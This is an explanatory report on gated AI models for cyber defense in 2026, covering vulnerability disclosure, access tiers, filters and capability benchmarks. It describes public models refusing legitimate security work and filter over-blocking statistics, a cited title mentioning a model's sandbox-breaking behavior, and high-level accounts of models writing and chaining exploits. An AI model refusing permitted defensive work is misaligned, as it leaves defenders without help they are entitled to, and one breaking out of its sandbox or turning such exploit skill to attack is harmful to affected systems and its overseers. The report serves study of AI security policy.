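# Restricted AI models for cyber defense: who depends on them and what follows

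## What restricted AI models changed in finding and fixing software flaws

Developers offer restricted AI models for cyber defense only to approved users, because the models are good enough at finding and attacking software flaws to be dangerous if anyone could use them. The practice became prominent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic, instead of releasing a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public, gave it to about 50 organizations that build or run important software. Its competitor OpenAI announced its own restricted model a week later, with wider access. Both companies aimed to let defenders repair software before attackers had equally good tools. The drawback is that a few companies now decide which defenders get that help.

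A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The provider is the company that runs a model and decides who may use it. Gated access means that only people or organizations the provider approves can use the model, or its full cyber abilities.

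### From discovery to installed fix

A typical example is a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Some versions skipped part of the check on certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could therefore forge a certificate and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the device.

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a long-standing American center that handles vulnerability reports, divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In this case Anthropic did the discovery, using Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the company's usual method. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no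 internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They run many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain a serious mistake. The model reads the code, guesses at a weakness and runs the program to test the guess. The researchers then give the report to a final copy and ask whether the flaw is real and interesting.

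People then take over and triage the reports, sorting them by whether they are true and how much harm the flaw could do. Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, rates its severity again, looks for an existing fix and writes to the maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who looks after an open-source project and decides what goes into it. Anthropic's own team did the triage for wolfSSL. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the company logged and reported the flaw on March 26, 2026, and received an acknowledgement the same day.

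Coordinated disclosure means telling a software's makers about a flaw in confidence and publishing it only after a fix or a deadline. The embargo is the period when only a chosen group knows about the flaw. The deadline exists because a vendor under no pressure may leave a flaw unfixed. For flaws Anthropic reports before the end of 2026, the deadline is 90 days. Starting January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens it to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress.

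wolfSSL's developers needed 13 days. They agreed that the flaw was critical, wrote the repair and shipped it in version 5.9.1 on April 8, with thanks to Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini in the release notes that Openwall (2026) carried on its security mailing list. The public record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, appeared the next day under the number CVE-2026-5194. On April 21 the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted there that it knew of no exploitation. Anthropic kept its technical report back until June 2.

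That delay protects people who have not yet installed the fix. A published fix reveals the flaw it corrects, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write working exploits from little more than a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Still, OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to announce a flaw publicly even when one of their own contributors found it, because users who never hear of it cannot protect themselves.

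Installing the fix is the slowest step, and how long it takes depends on who controls the software. Carlini also reported a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker run code in its kernel, the core of the system. FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026) records that one developer wrote the fix on March 24, a colleague reviewed it, and a third committed it on March 26 with the security officer's approval. The same day, FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory with the commands administrators needed to update and restart. wolfSSL, by contrast, is built into other companies' routers and industrial controllers, so each manufacturer has to build new firmware and each owner has to install it. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older devices may never get the fix.

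### The launch of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview would go to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It would not make Mythos Preview generally available, and it would release similar models widely only with safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organizations in June, and a program with three access tiers replaced the project in October.

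Anthropic held Mythos Preview back more because it could exploit flaws than because it could find them. Epoch AI explains that these are separate skills and that an attacker needs both. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to build an attack on it. The model's success at exploiting flaws alarmed them. Their previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it for a way to take over a remote machine and had a complete exploit the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say its ability to combine several weaknesses into one complete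 attack worried them most.

Removing a model's dangerous abilities and releasing the rest would deprive defenders of much of what they need. Someone who reports a flaw has to show that it is real, usually by producing the input that triggers it, which is also the first step in an attack. The demonstration that convinced wolfSSL's developers would also have helped a criminal impersonate a bank. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work. The skill came from general improvements in writing and reasoning about code, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Filters on the model's answers can separate the two uses only roughly. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate requests.

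OpenAI responded by loosening the model's restrictions and vetting users more closely. A week after Mythos Preview, it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security tasks. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had verified their identities. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," though OpenAI too began with a limited group of vetted users.

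*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, and Epoch AI judged the model a major advance in exploit development. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the launch of Mythos Preview a fantastic PR move and the claim that it finds flaws better than other models "just not true". He offered no test results, but the evaluations mostly concern attacking, so they don't rule out his view on finding flaws, which Anthropic itself concedes public models already do well.

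His complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Anthropic could describe very few of its findings at launch because almost all of them were still unfixed. Instead it published hashes, short fingerprints that commit the company to a document without revealing it. But when the wolfSSL report became public in June, Anthropic withheld the exact text outsiders need to recompute the hash, because it also mentions flaws that are still secret. The wolfSSL flaw was certainly real, since wolfSSL fixed it, but outsiders still depend heavily on Anthropic's word for the larger totals.

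The launch's main effect was to change where work piles up. In its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the limit on progress had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic (2026) knew of fixes for 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws it had disclosed by November 2.

### The case for favoring defenders

Giving defenders the better tool first was not a new idea in April 2026. The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* had worked it out under the name "differential access", which means shaping who can use advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. It gives AI developers three options, which shade into one another:

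- Promote Access suits models with modest abilities. The developer opens them to everyone and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access suits the middle range. Verified users get more of the model's abilities than the public does, in tiers, and the developer monitors what they do.
- Deny by Default is for the most dangerous abilities, such as a tool that would let a minor criminal group attack like a state. Only a few selected defenders get in, after strict vetting.

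The choice among them depends on the model, the defenders and the developer's goal. For the model, the paper borrows a British scale that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's rating is its highest score in any area, so one with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5. Defenders differ in maturity, meaning how securely and competently they could use the tool, and in criticality, meaning how much would break if they failed. The goal should be specific, because a developer who wants fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries will choose different defenders from one who wants to protect a power grid.

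Project Glasswing is closest to Deny by Default, and OpenAI's program is closer to Manage Access. The paper's examples of "keystone defenders", organizations high on both maturity and criticality, include Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. All six are among Glasswing's launch partners (Linux through its foundation). Anthropic's announcement does not mention the paper, and anyone sorting companies by reach would probably produce a similar list. The paper's other example is government security agencies, and none are among the named partners.

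*Asymmetry by Design* also acknowledges that strict limits can leave most defenders without the latest abilities while hostile states build or steal their own. The limits can also widen the gap between rich organizations and the water utilities, schools and hospitals that attackers already favor. For this reason, the paper proposes that critical organizations with weak security be among the first to get access. But it also strongly recommends a minimum standard of security and monitoring for everyone admitted, which many of those organizations would struggle to meet.

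### Dependence and concentration

Defensive dependence is a defender's reliance, for important work, on a tool that someone else can withdraw and that has no equal substitute at hand. Financial regulators already try to measure something close to this. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that authorities record how critical each outside AI service is to a bank and use the price and performance of rival services to judge how easily the bank could replace it.

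A bank with gated access to a model may depend on it for one task but not for another. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. That work matters and Anthropic could end the access, but a bank has other ways to catch fraud, such as calling the customer back on a known number. The bank does depend on the model to search its own payment software for deep flaws, because public models would find many of them but miss the most sophisticated, and the bank is unlikely to build a replacement. The Financial Stability Board notes that financial firms often have to choose between outside models and no generative AI at all.

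The volunteer maintainer of a small library may never use a restricted model. Other people use one and send reports, so if the reports stop, the maintainer hasn't lost a tool. Some maintainers have even asked Anthropic to slow down. A maintainer who gets access and uses the model to sort incoming reports could switch to a public model immediately. Maintainers become dependent when they need the restricted model to judge whether a subtle flaw is exploitable in code that many devices carry.

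A small country's cyber agency often acts as a coordinator, checking reports of software flaws and warning hospitals or power companies. If it uses a foreign company's restricted model for this work, it probably meets all three conditions, because the company can cut off access, the agency cannot build an equally capable model, and others wait for its warnings. An agency that never had access has none to lose, so it is excluded rather than dependent, and it may well be worse off.

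Concentration of security capacity differs from dependence. It means that a few organizations hold most of the ability to find and fix serious flaws, or decide who has it. Anthropic's sole control over Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an example. But a software company whose staff and public tools already found more flaws than it could repair did not depend on Anthropic's permission. Dependence can also exist without concentration. Suppose ten providers offered equally good models and each served a tenth of the world's banks. A bank that had built its scanning around one provider and needed six months to switch would still have no substitute on the day that provider cut it off. A second contract that the bank had already tested would help it, but the arrival of an eleventh provider would not.

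The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines "ICT concentration risk" as exposure to critical technology suppliers that makes a bank so dependent on them that a supplier's failure could endanger the bank's important functions or the stability of the EU's financial system. A single bank can therefore have concentration risk under this definition even when many suppliers compete in the market.

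## How defenders get access and how they can lose it

In April 2026, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. By December, security teams and individual maintainers could apply through a website, and OpenAI and Google had their own programs. The companies still set the rules for admission, and Anthropic's rules let it narrow or end a defender's access.

### From invited partners to open applications

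On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 200. The new members were based in over 15 countries, and many worked in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and computer hardware. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* named Samsung, Okta, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA among the new members.

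Anthropic chose these partners because their code reaches so many people that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company that sells software to hospitals meets this criterion better than a hospital does. The hospital still benefits if the vendor uses the model to fix its product, but it has no say in which of its vendors get access. Anthropic thought the program was far too small. It expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and 200 partners are at most a thousandth of that number.

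Anthropic then released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public in early June with filters that blocked dual-use security work, and Claude Mythos 5 went to approved users with some of those filters removed. (A US government order interrupted access to both later that month.)

In August Anthropic announced another route in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests patches, would now run on Mythos 5 for any customer on the Enterprise plan. The company reasoned that the riskiest user is one who can talk to the model directly and steer it toward an attack. Someone who receives only findings and proposed fixes has much less room to do that, so Anthropic doesn't need to vet each person. Someone who had stolen the code could still use the findings, but would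 have to write the exploit without the model's help.

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which since April had given vetted security teams looser filters on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The merged program keeps the Cyber Verification Program name and has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. According to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic considers the figure an undercount because it comes from a survey of a limited number of partners.

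Two days later Anthropic (2026) added a program that provides defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks with the models and with Anthropic engineers on site. In the same announcement, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Approved applicants can use it directly, and Enterprise customers outside the verification program can use it through Claude Security (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

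### How filters send people to the approved tiers

Most applicants come to these programs because a public model has refused their requests. The companies screen each request to the models they sell to everyone with automated filters called classifiers. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explained that the filters block work that almost always serves attackers, such as writing ransomware, for nearly everyone. They also block "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but a defender can apply to have that block lifted. By October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

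OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows with examples what approval changes. In these examples, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use, to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either refuses and offers a scanner for vulnerable versions, or the chat stops with a warning that links to the approval program. An approved defender gets a vulnerable test server and a working exploit, but the model declines if asked to run a command on a live website through the flaw. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds that attack, and in the example it broke into a test service.

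Because the refusal message includes an invitation to apply for access, applying soon becomes the easiest option for anyone whose job includes proving that flaws are real. A researcher who wrote about it for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude's filter one morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon. People who wait longer or never apply lose work or have to use a weaker tool. When Fable 5.2 blocks a security request, for example, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

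Anthropic loosened the filters in November. In early tests on its chat, coding and office products, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer for security requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The change helps programmers who tripped the filter by accident much more than professional testers, who still have to apply for access.

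### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that the company has revised several times, sets out the procedure as of early December 2026.

1. The applicant signs in to a verification website with a paid account and chooses to apply as a business or an individual. A company files one application, through an account owner or administrator.
2. Anthropic checks identity. An individual shows a physical passport, driver's license or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A company also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
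3. The applicant describes its security work and how it will use Claude. Approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems, plus independent research that it discloses responsibly. Work for clients needs a second application.
4. The applicant declares that it has the security controls its tier requires, and for the higher tiers supplies evidence of its experience.
5. It accepts the terms, which by default include data retention, meaning that Anthropic keeps records of what members do with the models so that it can look for misuse.
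6. Anthropic decides. On most business accounts an administrator then has to switch the access on for particular teams.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Security controls | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | No default limit | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days | Two days |
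| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Testing firms, companies' own attack teams and government teams | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Two weeks, and currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organizations only, after a review that involves the US government | Up to 25 | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | None |

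Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approved users can still get refusals for permitted work, which Anthropic attributes to filters it is still tuning.

Applicants for Red Team Access qualify mostly by submitting documents. A company's own team can submit a recognized security certificate, the name of its lead and proof that its members hold testing qualifications or have published research. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two qualified testers and a recent report or client reference. These rules suit established firms and exclude individuals, who can apply only for Defense Access regardless of their past findings.

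Data retention has a drawback that the table leaves out. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, described the program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for unfiltered models. A bank that searches its own payment software for flaws may leave Anthropic with a record of its unrepaired weaknesses, and Anthropic staff may read conversations that automated checks flag. Organizations that already have an exemption can avoid this, and Anthropic plans to let eligible members keep the data in cloud storage they control.

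Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access in depth, which they don't do for the other tiers. A foreign applicant therefore needs at least the US government's cooperation as well as Anthropic's consent. Applicants have to show that they have authority to test such systems and say what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic's help page doesn't name the government agency involved, give its criteria or explain what happens if the two reviewers disagree.

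### Refusal, withdrawal and the limits on products

In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave five kinds of reasons for turning an organization away:

- Its main business lies outside defense.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does.
- It operates in a risky environment, which takes in local law, the chance that someone diverts the model's abilities elsewhere, and the risk that "access could be compelled".
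- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, in which case Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach".
- It doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

Anthropic did not explain what "compelled" covers. It most naturally means that a government could force a company to hand over its access. If so, an honest company with excellent security could be rejected because of where it is based, and sending better evidence would not help. The December version of the page no longer includes the list and tells unsuccessful applicants that they can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days.

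Approved members can lose access too. In October Anthropic reserved the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" and gave no conditions. The December wording ties this to activity that violates Anthropic's policies, but Anthropic can make that judgment at any time in its "sole discretion", and it does not promise notice or a hearing. A team can also lose access by mistake. If a Red Team or Specialized member on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the program until the number comes back down. Administrators count toward the limit. From December 15, Defense Access members have to use phishing-resistant login and give up access keys, the secret strings programs use to sign in. A small team whose scanner relies on such a key has to rebuild that part.

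The rules on serving customers matter most to security companies, since one vendor may protect thousands of businesses that would never apply for access themselves. In October Anthropic allowed only managed services, in which the vendor's staff run the model and give the client a finished report or patch. It did not yet accept applications for products that customers operate, even if all they could do was press a start button. By December it had begun taking applications for "constrained" defensive products, whose customers cannot instruct the model or see its raw answers. Products that let customers type their own instructions remain ineligible. Each service or product needs its own approval, and a vendor that serves customers without it can lose its membership.

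### OpenAI's and Google's programs

OpenAI's program began before Glasswing. On February 5, 2026, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and a separate, invitation-only program for researchers who needed fewer restrictions. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the much larger program, whose top tiers gained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that can take apart a compiled program to look for flaws without needing the source code. OpenAI promised to admit people by clear, objective criteria and to automate the decisions over time.

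In May, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. An approved user of the ordinary model therefore missed little except the most aggressive kinds of testing.

In August OpenAI sorted its users into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which offers the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model can still refuse some requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The two tiers roughly match Anthropic's Defense and Red Team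 Access.

The gap between the tiers grew in November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. OpenAI gave it first to a small number of approved Red customers and said that all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. Defenders outside Red now lack access to a more capable model, while in May the restricted model had mostly been more permissive. OpenAI also let more organizations and individual researchers test Astra early for defensive work through Blue.

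Google joined in September with the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) presented as limited access for governments and trusted partners. On October 1 Google released its new model Gemini 4 Argon to this group without cyber guardrails. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) noted that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon also went first to vetted defenders at the end of October. Google had previously stressed a light, cheap model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code, so restricting access to its strongest models brought its approach closer to that of its two rivals.

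A defender whom Anthropic rejects can therefore try two other companies. This helps if the rejection was due to a missing document or an overworked reviewer. It may help less if the reason was the applicant's country or military customers, since any provider worried about misuse has reason to consider the same facts.

### Uneven access inside the US government

American agencies got the models at different times, even though the government helps decide who joins Anthropic's top tier. Some were among the first 50 Glasswing partners, according to RTTNews. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does both electronic spying and cyber defense, was using the newest version of Mythos by June but lost access under that month's order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

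Nextgov also called the wider rollout to government "rocky" at times, including for a key cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious candidate for access. It did not name the agency there, but the description fits CISA, which protects civilian federal networks and warns infrastructure operators about dangerous flaws. If CISA did wait, private companies knew more about the coming wave of vulnerabilities than the agency responsible for helping the rest of the country prepare for it.

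Part of the unevenness comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic called this retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on some military uses of its models. In March a federal judge blocked parts of the designation, along with an order to end all government use of Anthropic's products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so at least one agency in the department was relying on a company that the department had designated a risk.

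Technical rules slowed other agencies, many of which keep sensitive work in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government use. Mythos was not available there until November 30. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, including on work subject to US arms export rules. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, had already used Mythos Preview through the earlier limited program. One of its analysts reviewed eight live systems in twelve days, a job the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

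### The case for restriction, and the objection that nobody can appeal

The companies' argument for restriction starts from dual use. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a careful developer or from a thief with someone else's program. Critics accept this point. O'Shei (2026), who worries about the effects of gating, begins *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* by saying that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take the same reasoning.

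The argument also depends on filters being too crude to tell the two kinds of user apart. In its June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Fable 5 came out the same month with filters that blocked dual-use security work altogether. So the companies can restrain a public model, but only by also denying useful tools to honest people. This part of the argument is getting weaker. If Fable 5.2 really blocks 60% fewer security requests with no loss of protection, much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary, and better filters may make more of it unnecessary.

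The companies can't tell a request's purpose from the request itself, so they check who sends it. Passport checks and testing certificates make misuse harder to carry out and easier to trace, but they don't prove good intentions or stop a dishonest employee or a criminal with a stolen login. Anthropic's program addresses the remaining risk with short-lived keys, user limits and retained records.

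In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, and OpenAI also speaks of a narrowing window. If that is right, a few months of privileged access would let defenders repair the most widely used software before the attacks begin. But that benefit depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries, and so far they haven't. It also shrinks as open-weight models improve, and around the end of June Nextgov reported that Chinese open models had already begun to show similar abilities.

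The main objection is that private companies are handing out a public good, and that the people they refuse have nowhere to appeal. Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't use up. Access to Mythos isn't one, because Anthropic excludes people from it. A repaired open-source library is much closer, since everyone who updates it benefits. The objection is therefore strongest when it concerns who gets the best model first, because a company's choice influences whose software gets repaired first. A test based on 100 million affected people will tend to favor a popular browser over the control software for a rare medical device.

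O'Shei adds that restricting access protects firms that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while independent maintainers face automated discovery tools without a corporate budget. This is only partly true of Anthropic's program. A maintainer can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan and should hear back within two days, although on the cheapest plan every use of Mythos costs extra. The criticism applies better to Red Team Access, which requires background checks and managed devices and excludes individuals.

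OpenAI made much the same objection to central control in April, when it wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Automated checks against published criteria would partly address this objection. But when GPT-6 Cyber came out in November, OpenAI itself chose a small first group of users.

The companies can reasonably reply that sellers of dangerous goods routinely choose their customers, and that a defender they refuse can still use the public models or try a competitor. Governments might not treat defenders more gently, since the most abrupt loss of access in 2026 came from a government order. After talks with officials in June, OpenAI limited the first release of three GPT-5.6 models, but said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term rule.

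None of this explains the missing appeal process. In July Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and gave them a form to contest the decision. The October and December versions of its help page don't mention the form, although by then the program had grown and the top tier involved the government. Applying again is a fair remedy for someone who left out a certificate, but the same company then reviews the same case, and an applicant who was never told why they were refused can only guess what to change. Anthropic could give written reasons and have a different person reconsider disputed cases while keeping all its current security controls.

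## How large the advantage of access is and how long it lasts

A defender whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away goes without the restricted model's advantage over generally available models for as long as that advantage lasts. In the 2026 tests, the advantage amounted to several months of progress at attacking software and much less at finding flaws in it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, have been matching the strongest closed models on cyber tasks about four to seven months later.

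### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' attacking skill in two ways. In narrow tasks, a model has to break into one small target. In cyber ranges, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

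In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the steps on average and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

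OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public. Soon after Glasswing's launch, a defender without an invitation could therefore pay for a model that did as well on this range as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested. GPT-5.5's filters would have refused much of the work, and approval mattered to that defender largely because it lifted them.

Epoch AI found a wider gap when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. People who thought the two models were equal had often looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests too easy to show a difference.

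AISI's ranges were also easier than real networks. The attacker started with a foothold inside, no human defenders or defensive software responded, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The April result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, badly protected network, but not how it would do against a bank with a security team on duty.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. In August, OpenAI had recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to most approved defenders. An approved defender's lead lasts only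 if the provider keeps supplying its newest model.

### Finding flaws with public models

Most defenders need to find flaws far more often than they need to take over a network. The most direct comparison on that skill is *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, by Vidoc Security, which sells code-scanning tools. Its engineers gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the files containing flaws that Anthropic had made public in five programs. The model split each file into chunks, and a separate copy examined each chunk and could look at other files to check a suspicion. Each model had three attempts per case, and scanning a file cost less than $30.

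Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the flaws in FreeBSD and in Botan, a cryptography library, in every attempt. Opus 4.6 found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Neither model reproduced the FFmpeg flaw or the wolfSSL flaw.

The wolfSSL attempts came close to identifying the bug. In one run, the model's output flagged that the code calculated the expected length of a hash and then ignored the result, but described the problem as a length mismatch. The code actually never checked whether the type of hash suited the type of key, a much more serious mistake in software that checks certificates. A maintainer who received that report would have opened the right function but could easily have rated the bug as minor.

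*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* is by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws. Fort gave eight small or cheap models only the faulty FreeBSD function and some context about what it does. All eight spotted the mistake, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Results varied widely on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and only one model worked out the whole problem.

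A reader then pointed out that one of the models had also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran the old and repaired versions through six models, three times each. All six found the real flaw every time, but three also falsely reported one in the repaired code every time, and only one model never did. If a scanner reports the same flaw before and after the repair, a person still has to do all the checking.

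Neither Vidoc nor Fort tested an open search, in which a model isn't told where to look. This matters because, as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, much of the search is over once someone knows which component contains the flaw, and a defender with millions of lines of code pays mainly for the failed runs before a model looks in the right place. Fort acknowledged that his models had not searched a whole codebase, but, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes, people often cited his results as if they had.

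The models Fort tested also fell short at building attacks. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker deliver only about 300 at a time. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 network requests. When Fort described the constraint to his models, none suggested splitting the attack this way, though several proposed other solutions that he did not test.

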